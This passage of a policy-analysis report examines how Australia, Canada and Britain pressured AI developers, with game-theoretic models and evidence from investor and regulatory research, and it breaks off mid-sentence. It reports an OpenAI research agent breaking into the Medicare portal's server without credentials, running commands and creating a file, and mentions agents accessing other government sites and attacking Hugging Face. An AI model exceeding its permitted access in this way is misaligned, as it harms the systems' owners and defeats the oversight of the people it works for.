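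OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Canberra time, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of some internal files, listed others and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

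An early Associated Press story, carried by KBIA as *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, dated the break-in to 18 July, a month later than the documents do. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 18 June, which is consistent with the documents because it was still 18 June in California when the break-in happened.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. It used an address where the public can report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and evidence.

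Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email the next afternoon. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

The break-in went unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI took another 29 days to report it, and officials took nine more to tell the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but Gallagher admitted that her officials could have managed the inbox better, and said that it attracted hoaxes.

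OpenAI could probably have reached someone more senior. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman in September, about a week before the government received formal notice. If so, they met about three weeks after OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so its report needs to be confirmed by a stronger source. Altman also may not have known about the incident by then.

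### Two weeks of private contact

In the private phase, Australian officials mainly needed to know what the agent had done. Gallagher said they weren't confident they knew until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on Tuesday 22 September. The company also shared details of the flaw, and the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The briefing was useful, but it is weak evidence that Australia had leverage, because OpenAI had offered one in its first email.

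Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They had some reason to, because on 16 September the company had published a framework for reporting "misalignment", where a model acts in ways nobody intended, along with six reports of it. If OpenAI had announced the Medicare case first, it could have presented itself as open and left ministers to explain why they had said nothing. This worry may have shortened the private phase. Albanese went public about five days after his office learned of the breach, which left little time to find out what private requests could achieve.

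Australia also wanted other things from OpenAI. Startup Daily reported that before the breach the company had won two small federal contracts, one worth A$25,000, and had sent executives to Australia to discuss data centres. The government was also encouraging AI companies to train models in the country, which it thought would give it more "access and influence", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

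There were limits to what Australia would give up for this. It had refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law for model training, and told them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders instead, according to Computertrends' *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The contracts were too small for either side to use as a threat, and Australia would lose nothing immediately if an investment still under discussion fell through.

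Australia depended more on OpenAI for information. In October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed before a parliamentary committee that the government might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. A government in this position has to be careful about how it reacts to a late report, because if it punishes the company that reports and can't catch one that doesn't, the next company may not report at all.

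### Albanese goes public

Albanese and Altman spoke by phone on 23 September, while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained about the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice. By Albanese's account, Altman conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". Albanese told reporters about the breach the same day. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that he also described it in a speech to the UN.

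The call was therefore private for a few hours at most. The only account of it comes from the government, as with Burnham's calls to Amodei and Hassabis two months later. Albanese described a complaint but didn't mention a specific demand, so nobody can check whether OpenAI met one.

Albanese also announced that a taskforce from his own department, the cyber security agencies, Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute would review how the government had handled the incident and why it had missed the break-in. Officials would also seek advice on whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) noted that Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 had already led to a dispute with American technology companies and criticism from Washington. Albanese therefore risked worsening those tensions as well as losing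 OpenAI's goodwill.

OpenAI apologised publicly within a week. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that by 29 September OpenAI had agreed to send Kwon to Sydney to appear before the parliamentary committee. At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner. It had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by then OpenAI had confirmed that its models had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

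In early November, seven weeks after Albanese had raised the possibility of charges, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Apparently no other agency had opened one either. One reason may be that the agent had broken no current law. HeadTopics reported that it had not, but Albanese avoided a direct answer when reporters asked him about this.

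### Did OpenAI start reporting incidents faster?

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said the monitoring had enabled the company to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The premier had said that an OpenAI agent got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

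Forty-eight hours is much shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare break-in after recording it, but this is one case, and the figure comes from the company. It isn't clear whether Kwon counted from the intrusion or from its discovery. The alarm should help OpenAI notice a break-in sooner, but someone still has to decide to tell the victim. Kwon said the company had learned to give notice "even with partial information" and to make sure the notice reached the right parts of a government.

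Australian pressure can't have caused all of these changes, because OpenAI had begun to report more openly before Albanese said anything. The company published its misalignment framework three days before his office learned of the Medicare case. The framework came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that had already forced the company to explain itself.

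The framework left out the Medicare case, even though OpenAI had known about it for over a month. Tom's Hardware explained that incidents affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons, and that OpenAI aims to publish a first notice about them as soon as possible. There is a good case for not publishing a flaw until the victim has fixed it, but that doesn't justify waiting to tell the victim.

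By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its models. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. One complaint from the Australian government is unlikely to have prompted a search of this size.

OpenAI could help show how much Australia mattered by publishing, for each organisation, the dates on which it discovered the incident and gave notice. If the delay between the two had already shrunk in August, the Hugging Face attack would be the more likely cause. If it shrank only after 23 September, including for organisations in other countries, Albanese's criticism would look much more important.

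### The law Australia plans for 2027

Australia was moving towards AI legislation before it knew about the break-in. It had dropped plans for ten mandatory "guardrails" in 2025, Region (2026) reported, but changed course in July 2026, when *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) promised national standards for AI. OpenAI therefore knew that a law was likely when it emailed Services Australia that September. The prospect of a law may have encouraged OpenAI to report the break-in, but had not led it to do so in the first four weeks after the discovery.

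The incident influenced what the government wanted to put in the law. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the taskforce's review and said that a new regulator would enforce safety duties. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that broke those duties, refused independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or failed to tell the government "rapidly" about cyber incidents. The government was also considering making companies publish their safety frameworks, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relayed a Guardian report.

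The review also proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a developer could be guilty if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop this. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would deal with the weakness in the threat of prosecution in September, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company had intended the intrusion.

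The recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that it created no duty and set no start date, although some news reports described the reporting duty as settled. The legislation was also delayed. In September Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, hoped to introduce bills before the end of the year and pass them in early 2027. By November the government expected to announce details by the end of 2026 and introduce the legislation in 2027.

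OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of intrusions by their agents. This was probably a small concession, because the duty would also bind their rivals and companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Support for the new criminal offence would be a larger concession, and so better evidence that Australia had influenced them.

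### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. Police said the attacker died by suicide.

OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some wanted to call the police. Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use* reported that the company did not find a credible or imminent threat, its threshold for referring a user to the police. It banned the account but did not contact the police.

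A referral might not have prevented the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had visited the attacker's home before, according to TAG24's *Canada summons OpenAI leadership to explain failure*, so they knew something about the household. But they didn't have the conversations that had worried OpenAI's staff.

The right threshold for referring users to the police is hard to set. A lower one would alert the police to more dangerous people, but also to many more users who were writing fiction or talking about violent thoughts they would never act on. Laura Huey, a professor of sociology at Western University in Ontario, pointed out that people use AI apps for psychological counselling. Some of them might stop if they expected the company to call the police. To judge a threshold, a government would need the company's figures on how many accounts it flags and how many it refers, and the police's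 figures on what they find.

The day after the attack, a British Columbia official met OpenAI in a meeting arranged weeks earlier to discuss whether the company might open an office in Canada. On 12 February OpenAI asked the province for the RCMP's contact details, and a provincial official put the company in touch with the police. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) quoted the province as saying that OpenAI had not told anyone in government that it might hold evidence about the shootings.

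OpenAI had good reasons to take evidence to the police rather than to politicians, and the employees who came to discuss an office may have known nothing about the account. Still, in both this meeting and the one Marles reportedly had with Altman, OpenAI was discussing other business with a government while it held information about a serious incident, and ministers didn't get that information from either meeting. A government that hopes to learn about dangers through a friendly relationship with a developer has to ask about them, and even then the people it meets may not know.

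### Four days in February

Canadian ministers did not know about the banned account before the Journal's report on Friday 20 February, so they could not have pressed OpenAI about it privately before then. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, contacted the company that weekend and issued a critical public statement. His staff met company representatives on Sunday. On Monday he told reporters that he had summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff from the United States to a meeting in Ottawa on Tuesday.

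Solomon wanted OpenAI's safety representatives to explain their safety protocols and how they decided which cases to send to the police. He mentioned privacy and online harms bills that were in preparation, and said "all options" were on the table. Castanet's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* noted that he would not say whether the government meant to regulate chatbots. The threat of a law was therefore real but vague. The summons was a political demand, not a court order, and OpenAI agreed to come.

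Solomon did not get a full picture from what OpenAI told him in Ottawa. In September, seven months after he had summoned the company, the American magazine Mother Jones published details of the attacker's alleged conversations with ChatGPT. Solomon responded that he hadn't been aware of their extent, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT interactions* (2026). Privacy rules or the police investigation may have limited what OpenAI could tell him.

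The timing also makes it difficult to credit the summons with any change in OpenAI's rules for contacting the police. Between Friday and Monday, the company faced a damaging news report, a private meeting, a public summons and talk of new laws. A later change could have been a response to any of these, or to the deaths themselves. Identifying the cause would take more than the date OpenAI adopted a new rule. Internal drafts might be enough, particularly if they showed that staff were already rewriting the rule before the Journal's story.

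### British Columbia turns to the courts

British Columbia relied more on the law than Ottawa did. In July it said it might sue, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. may 'use the courts' to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), and by late September it had sued OpenAI and Altman. According to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026), the province's attorney general said on 25 September that she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

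British Columbia's privacy commissioner, an independent official, also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company had been willing to send executives to Ottawa and later to Sydney, but executives can choose what to explain more freely in a meeting than when they have to hand over documents. OpenAI may also worry that the province would use the documents in its lawsuit. Legal pressure can therefore make a company less candid in private talks, even if it eventually brings out more information.

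### What came before each change

The table lists OpenAI's main actions in both countries and the pressure known to have come before each one.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Sought contact with the Canadian police | The shooting; no known government request |
| By 23 February | Agreed to send safety staff to Ottawa | Press report, the minister's critical statement and private contact; he announced the summons and mentioned new laws on 23 February |
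| 10 September | Reported the Medicare break-in | Its own review and Australia's July plan for AI standards; no request, since Australia didn't know |
| 16 September | Published its misalignment framework | The Hugging Face attack in July; Australian leaders had not yet complained |
| 22 September | Briefed Australian officials | Private contact, after its own offer of a briefing |
| By 29 September | Apologised and agreed to send Kwon to parliament | Albanese's call, his public statement and the review of possible crimes |
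| By 6 October | Began real-time monitoring and gave New South Wales notice within 48 hours | The Hugging Face attack, and possibly the Australian criticism; the exact start date is unclear |
| 6 October | Told parliament that it would welcome mandatory reporting | Public criticism and a planned law |
| By 30 October | Challenged the order for documents in British Columbia | A legal order and a lawsuit |

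The two cases don't show the separate effects of private requests, public exposure and legal threats, because neither government used one kind of pressure alone for long enough to see its effect. Publicity seems the most likely cause of the Australian apology, because OpenAI had been in private contact with officials for nearly two weeks but apologized only after Albanese spoke publicly. But he also raised the possibility of criminal charges that day, which may also have contributed.

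The cases also differ in ways unrelated to the kind of pressure. OpenAI risked fairly little by apologising for the Medicare break-in, since the agent had taken mostly harmless statistics and the Prime Minister called the direct consequences minor. In Canada eight people had died, and an admission of fault could cost the company a great deal in court. It would be better to compare similar incidents in several countries, some of which complained only in private. Some of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has notified probably complained only in private, but they have little reason to tell anyone.

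## Does private pressure work better than public pressure?

Private pressure works better when a developer doesn't want to be seen giving in, and public pressure works better when it doesn't want to be seen refusing. The effects of the two can't be separated in the Australian and Canadian disputes with OpenAI, but researchers who study shareholders, safety inspectors and human rights campaigns have had far more cases to compare. However, few of those cases involved a government that needed its target's products.

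### When publicity helps and when it hurts

Suppose that meeting a request would cost a developer $c$, and that refusing would cost it $t$ on average, counting whatever the government might do in response. If the government asks privately, the developer agrees when

$$c \le t$$

A public demand adds two costs. If the developer gives in, it also pays $k$, because other governments may make similar demands or somebody suing the company may treat the concession as an admission. If it refuses, it also loses $r$ in reputation. It now agrees when

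$$c + k \le t + r$$

Publicity therefore makes agreement more likely if $r$ is larger than $k$, and less likely if $k$ is larger.

These numbers are only illustrative. If a law that would cost the developer 100 has a 25 percent chance of passing, $t$ is 25. With $c = 30$, $r = 20$ and $k = 5$, the developer refuses a private request because $c$ is more than $t$, but accepts a public one because $c + k = 35$ is less than $t + r = 45$. With $c = 20$, $r = 5$ and $k = 20$, it accepts a private request because $c$ is less than $t$, but refuses a public one because $c + k = 40$ is more than $t + r = 30$.

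Only damage that the developer can still avoid counts towards $r$. Once a newspaper has reported a failure, some customers will leave no matter what the company does next, so losing them gives it no reason to change. For some companies, $r$ may even be negative. When Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, it gained support from former security officials and employees of rival companies, and it kept its reputation for caution.

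Going public may also raise $t$. A minister who threatens a law in a speech will look weak if he later drops the idea, so the developer has more reason to believe him. Political scientists call this an audience cost. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) shows why private threats may work in an international crisis, although the usual models of audience costs suggest that leaders must make their threats publicly. In Kurizaki's model, the leaders on both sides have an audience at home. A private threat is less credible, but the leader who receives it can back down without losing support at home, so it could be just as compelling as a fully credible public threat.

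Kurizaki's model is about states that risk war and is more complicated than the inequality above, but the political damage from backing down plays the same role in it as $k$ does here. A chief executive has to worry about employees, investors and rivals instead of voters, and a concession to one government may bring requests from several others.

A private message can also be clearer. *Public and Private Signals*, by Katagiri and Min, analyses more than 18,000 declassified documents on how the US government judged threats during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963. It argues that public statements contain more noise than private ones, so the other side may miss a threat or not take it seriously. AI ministers' speeches have a similar problem because they are usually meant for voters and the minister's own party as well as developers. An official who writes to a company can name the model, the flaw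 and the fix she wants.

### What investors win in private

Large investors have left unusually good records of private pressure on companies. Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998), in *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, studied letters between TIAA-CREF, an American pension fund manager, and 45 companies it contacted about corporate governance between 1992 and 1996. TIAA-CREF reached agreement with more than 95 percent of the companies. The researchers independently verified that at least 87 percent had taken steps to keep their promises.

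These letters show what the investor asked for, and the researchers documented what the companies did, but it is harder to tell how much the letters influenced them. The researchers' figures include no similar companies that TIAA-CREF did not target, and some of the 45 might have made the changes anyway. TIAA-CREF also chose which companies to target and what to ask for, so it may have asked mainly for things it expected to get.

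In *Active ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) studied a much larger set of requests about environmental, social and governance matters. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, one large investor pressed 613 American companies on 2,152 occasions between 1999 and 2009, through letters, emails, calls, conversations with managers and shareholder votes. Shareholders earned abnormal returns of 7.1 percent after successful requests and no abnormal returns after unsuccessful ones. The changes therefore don't seem to have hurt investors, although well-run companies may have been more likely both to agree to requests and to do well.

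The investor was more likely to succeed if the company worried about its reputation and could make the change. This suggests that $r$ matters even in private talks, since a manager who gets a letter from a big shareholder may worry that the complaint will become public.

AI developers have both of these traits. They care about their reputations, and in June 2026 Anthropic took less than three weeks to build a new safeguard that the US government would accept. But governments are in a different position from shareholders. Managers have some reason to trust a shareholder's advice because the shareholder profits if it raises the share price, whereas a government may ask for something that lowers the price. An investor in hundreds of companies can also risk falling out with one of them, but Britain has testing arrangements with only a few leading developers, and losing any of them would be a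 serious setback.

### Publishing a company's violations

Some of the best evidence on public criticism of companies comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that inspects workplaces. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules, but only if the penalty was above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A factory with a penalty just above the cutoff is much like one just below it, except that only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the penalty.

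The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about one company, other companies within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations. Other researchers had found a 48 percent drop at workplaces that OSHA inspected directly. By the calculation in *Regulation by shaming*, OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Injuries were also lower at these other workplaces, so the companies weren't just getting better at hiding violations from inspectors.

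The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions, probably because bad publicity helps workers make demands and unions help them press those demands. If so, the companies mainly feared their own staff. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they are hard to replace and can easily move to a rival. Public criticism might therefore influence a developer through its employees, particularly if it concerns a failing they already worry about.

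A government that wanted to copy OSHA would face two difficulties. First, OSHA announced violations its own inspectors had found, and it had legal powers to inspect and fine. AISI has no such powers, and it could lose access to a company's next model if it embarrassed the company. Second, a press release in Johnson's study could influence many nearby workplaces, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the figure of 210 inspections doesn't apply to them. These developers follow each other closely, though, so public criticism of one might still lead the others to improve.

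### Naming and shaming states

Critics of a government may often need something from it, as Britain does from AI developers. In *Sticks and Stones*, a 2008 study of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, Hafner-Burton tested whether human rights improved after public criticism. She counted Amnesty International's press releases and background reports on each country, articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and critical resolutions by the UN Commission on Human Rights. She looked at how each government behaved afterwards, taking account of its earlier abuses and the country's wealth, population, wars and political system.

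In the year after Amnesty criticised a government, political terror, which includes torture and killings, tended to rise slightly. Torture and disappearances also tended to rise slightly when more of the three sources criticised a country, with torture rising about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 2 for each extra source. Governments seemed to do better on political rights, for example by holding elections. This improvement could easily have been chance in the main estimates, but it was clearer three years after the criticism.

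Hafner-Burton suggested two reasons for the difference. A leader can pass an electoral law more easily than he can control every police officer, and some leaders use violence to cancel out the reforms they have just made. Developers, too, might improve only what outsiders can see. If a minister criticises a company for publishing a safety report late, the company can publish the next one on time without doing any more testing. The minister would need to check the testing as well as the date.

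An important weakness of the study is that critics don't choose countries at random. In 2000, the targets of Amnesty's ten most intense campaigns included Britain and the United States, but only three of the eleven countries with the worst scores for terror. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this and warned readers to be especially careful with the corrected results on terror. Her data also didn't cover private diplomacy, so she couldn't compare it with public pressure. Eleven years later, Snyder (2019) still considered the evidence on shaming mixed and the theory behind it even weaker.

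In *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, Myrick and Weinstein examined public and private pressure together by studying an American campaign to free twenty female political prisoners. They compared these prisoners with women the State Department had considered for the campaign but not chosen, and with other women in prison in the same countries at the same time. Both comparisons suggested that the campaign was highly effective. The sample is small, and officials may have picked prisoners they expected to be freed, although the first comparison partly addresses the second problem.

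The researchers then interviewed American officials and analysed media coverage to find out why the campaign had worked. They found that the publicity had broken a deadlock inside the US government. Officials who cared about the prisoners used the attention to overcome resistance from colleagues with other priorities, and then negotiated privately and offered specific inducements. The researchers found little sign that the campaign had embarrassed the foreign governments or led other countries to act.

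This finding may transfer to AI better than the others because it concerns the government applying the pressure. Ministers who disagree about how hard to press a developer can put off a decision while nobody outside is watching. A newspaper story or a parliamentary question may force them to take a position, even if it has no effect on the developer. Publicity could have this effect in London whether or not it helped AISI regain access to American models in October 2026.

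The timing of public criticism probably matters too. *The World*'s *Protest projections* (2022) describes research by Gruffydd-Jones on Chinese political prisoners who sought attention for their cases between 1994 and 2017. He recorded whether human rights groups, major international media or the US State Department had highlighted each case, and whether the prisoner was released early. International attention helped, but only if it came early in the case. One possible reason is that officials find it harder to reverse a decision once they have defended it. A developer is probably also more willing to change a model before it has announced a release date and told customers that the model is safe.

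Criticism from a rival state may make things worse. In 2014 the American senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident. Some people in China responded by suggesting "Snowden Street" as the American embassy's address. A researcher writing about the episode in Public Seminar argues that shaming often provokes resistance, and that the outcome depends on the relationship between the two states. In the inequality, hostility between governments increases $k$. An American developer might find it easier to give in publicly to an ally like Australia than to China, but people in Washington could still criticize it for obeying a foreign government.

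### Grok's sexualised images

Public pressure played a leading part in a dispute over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social media platform, were using Grok to make real people in photographs appear undressed. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that over half contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those images showed people who appeared to be women. Such images aren't necessarily illegal, so the figures don't measure how many offences took place.

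Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026. It gave the company until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Britain's data protection regulator said on 7 January that it had asked X and xAI how they were complying with the law. Ireland's online safety regulator was discussing the reports with the European Commission that week. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

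By 15 January X had announced that it had acted to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that the restriction applied in places where such images are illegal. The restriction did not work well at first. According to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), it reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok Assistant on X. People in Britain, France and Belgium could also reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear that morning.

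Ofcom (2026) called X's announcement "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The investigation was still under way on 3 February, when Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of its powers over chatbots. It could investigate X, which spread the images, as a platform where users share content, but it couldn't investigate xAI, which made the model, for providing Grok. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that xAI's service doesn't let users share content with each other or search the web in the ways that would bring it under the Online Safety Act.

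X announced its change ten days after Ofcom first contacted it and three days after the formal investigation began. Public and legal pressure probably caused the change, because X had a strong reason to act and acted very quickly. But the company was facing several regulators, a possible fine, and criticism from ministers and campaigners at the same time. Both $r$ and $t$ in the inequality had gone up, and nobody can say which mattered more.

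Governments also had unusual advantages in this case. Almost nobody defends sexualised images of children, so refusing to act would have damaged X's reputation badly. X could also keep the feature elsewhere by blocking the images only where they are illegal. Britain's memoranda of understanding were with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so ministers had less cooperation to lose by criticising xAI.

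Anybody with an X account could see the problem and test the fix within hours, so it was difficult for X to pretend that the work was finished. Outsiders can't check a developer's work this way when a government asks it to protect its model weights or fix a safeguard against biological weapons. The developer could announce a change but do very little, in which case a public demand would have produced mainly an announcement.

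### What secrecy costs

Private pressure also has disadvantages that the inequality leaves out, because they affect other companies and the public. Officials may treat favoured developers more gently, for example by requiring a month of testing from one company and only a phone call from another, and neither company would know enough to complain. Smaller American laboratories already suspect something like this because the US government won't publish its rules for reviewing models.

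Officials may also come to see things as the industry does, which economists call regulatory capture. They rely on developers for information and access, and some may hope to work for one later. If no outsider can read their requests, officials can weaken them without anyone noticing. Parliament then can't tell whether ministers failed to get a safety commitment, gave it up in exchange for a data centre, or never asked for one.

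*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that US bank regulators issued more enforcement orders and intervened sooner after Congress required them in 1989 to publish the orders. Regulators also acted sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that public attention was at least part of the reason. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same law reformed other parts of bank regulation during a serious banking crisis.

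Publication also had drawbacks. The orders became longer and more complicated, with more boilerplate, so each one may have been less informative. Regulators relied more on signs of trouble that the public could also see, perhaps because those were easier to defend. According to Chicago Booth, a 2020 version of the research found that banks with published orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks that had received orders under the old rules. They also failed nearly nine months earlier. Depositors had read about the orders and withdrawn their money. Some of these banks may have deserved to close, but the publicity may have destroyed others that the regulator was trying to repair.

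Publicity is less dangerous for an AI developer than for a bank, which can fail within a week if its depositors withdraw their money. This assumes that the government leaves out the details of unfixed flaws.

Supporters of private talks reply that companies share information in them that they would withhold if asked publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic might not have explained their safeguards to AISI if they had expected their answers to appear in a newspaper or in court. This is a serious argument, because AISI can't find flaws in a model it has never seen.

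There is a case for keeping the technical details confidential, but most of the accountability problem comes from hiding other things. A government could keep a dated record of every request, the company's answer and what happened next, and publish it after a year with the sensitive details removed. Developers might still be a little less candid, and officials might start writing in the vague language that bank regulators adopted. If these effects did too much harm, a few legislators could instead read the full record in confidence, as members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee do with secret material about the intelligence agencies.

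### Starting privately and setting a deadline

A government can also start with a private request and tell the developer what it will publish if the developer hasn't agreed by a certain date. Security researchers often do this with software flaws, reporting them privately to the maker and publishing them after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay.

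Suppose the developer is sure that the government will go public. If it refuses in private, it will soon face a public demand, and will then choose whichever is cheaper, giving in at a cost of $c + k$ or refusing at a cost of $t + r$. By agreeing before the deadline it pays only $c$. It will therefore agree early whenever

$$c \le t + r$$

This condition is easier to meet than either of the earlier ones because refusing would hurt the developer's reputation, but the developer can still avoid the harm of giving in publicly. The table shows four examples, all with $t = 25$.

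| $c$ | $r$ | $k$ | Private request | Public demand | Private request with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 | Refuses | Agrees | Agrees before the deadline |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | Agrees | Refuses | Agrees before the deadline |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees before the deadline |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In the third example, the government can get its way by threatening to go public, even though actually doing so would fail, provided the developer believes the threat. If the developer thinks the government will go public with probability $q$, its expected loss from refusing is $25(1 - q) + 45q$, so it will agree only if $q$ is at least 0.75. It has good reason to be sceptical, because going public would gain the government nothing in this dispute, and a dependent state might lose access to the next model. The threat is more believable in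 the first example, where a public demand would work and $q$ needs to be only 0.5.

TIAA-CREF's negotiations are some of the closest real-world evidence for this approach. If a company didn't agree to a proposal, shareholders could vote on it, and the result would be public. Carleton and colleagues found that the two sides agreed without a vote in more than 70 percent of cases. Their data don't show whether managers settled to avoid a vote or because they didn't mind the request.

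The Grok dispute is a weaker test of private pressure because Grok's images were already causing a scandal. Ofcom set a deadline and opened a public investigation three days after the deadline passed. But X could not have given in unnoticed, so it had less reason to settle early.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline too, and Anthropic refused. Newspapers had covered the dispute for weeks by then, and the two limits mattered a great deal to the company. Giving in would have done it serious harm, and it could expect some admiration for refusing. A deadline has little effect when $c$ is that high and $r$ is low or negative.

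The deadline should depend on the request. A company can answer a question in a few days, as Ofcom expected X to do, but repairing a safeguard may take weeks. If the danger would begin with a model's release, the deadline has to come before then. The government should also say exactly what it will publish. If a safeguard hasn't been fixed, the government could name the model and the kind of harm but leave out the method of attack.

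If the developer agrees, the government has to be discreet. A minister who boasts about the concession causes the harm that the company gave in to avoid, and the next company will expect the same treatment. Discretion conflicts with the public's interest in knowing what the government asked for. Publishing a record a year later may be an acceptable compromise, because by then the developer will often have moved on to newer models. In the third example, the developer would still agree if it expected the later publication to cost it no more than 5.

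A warning also gives the developer time to publish its own version of events first, as Australian officials feared OpenAI would do after the Medicare break-in. An American developer could also use the time to ask the US government to intervene. The government giving the warning can reduce these risks by setting a shorter deadline, but the developer would then have less time to make the repair.

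## Laws, alternative suppliers and joint action behind private talks

A threat to go public won't move a developer that expects admiration for refusing. A government then needs to back its private request with a law that penalizes refusal, another supplier, or other states making the same demand. It has to prepare these before the dispute begins. The European Union has gone furthest with law. Its members depend on American models much as Britain does, so the EU's experience is the best evidence of what legal powers add to private talks.

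### The EU's powers over developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office could only deal with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The office spent part of that year on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

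A voluntary code of practice gave both sides a text to discuss. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it and that most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta did not. OpenAI said it had worked closely with the Commission on the code. A developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act, so the code is backed by law, unlike the White House accord. The companies' involvement may have softened the code, but it will also make it harder for them to call its requirements unreasonable.

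On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the steps it can take:

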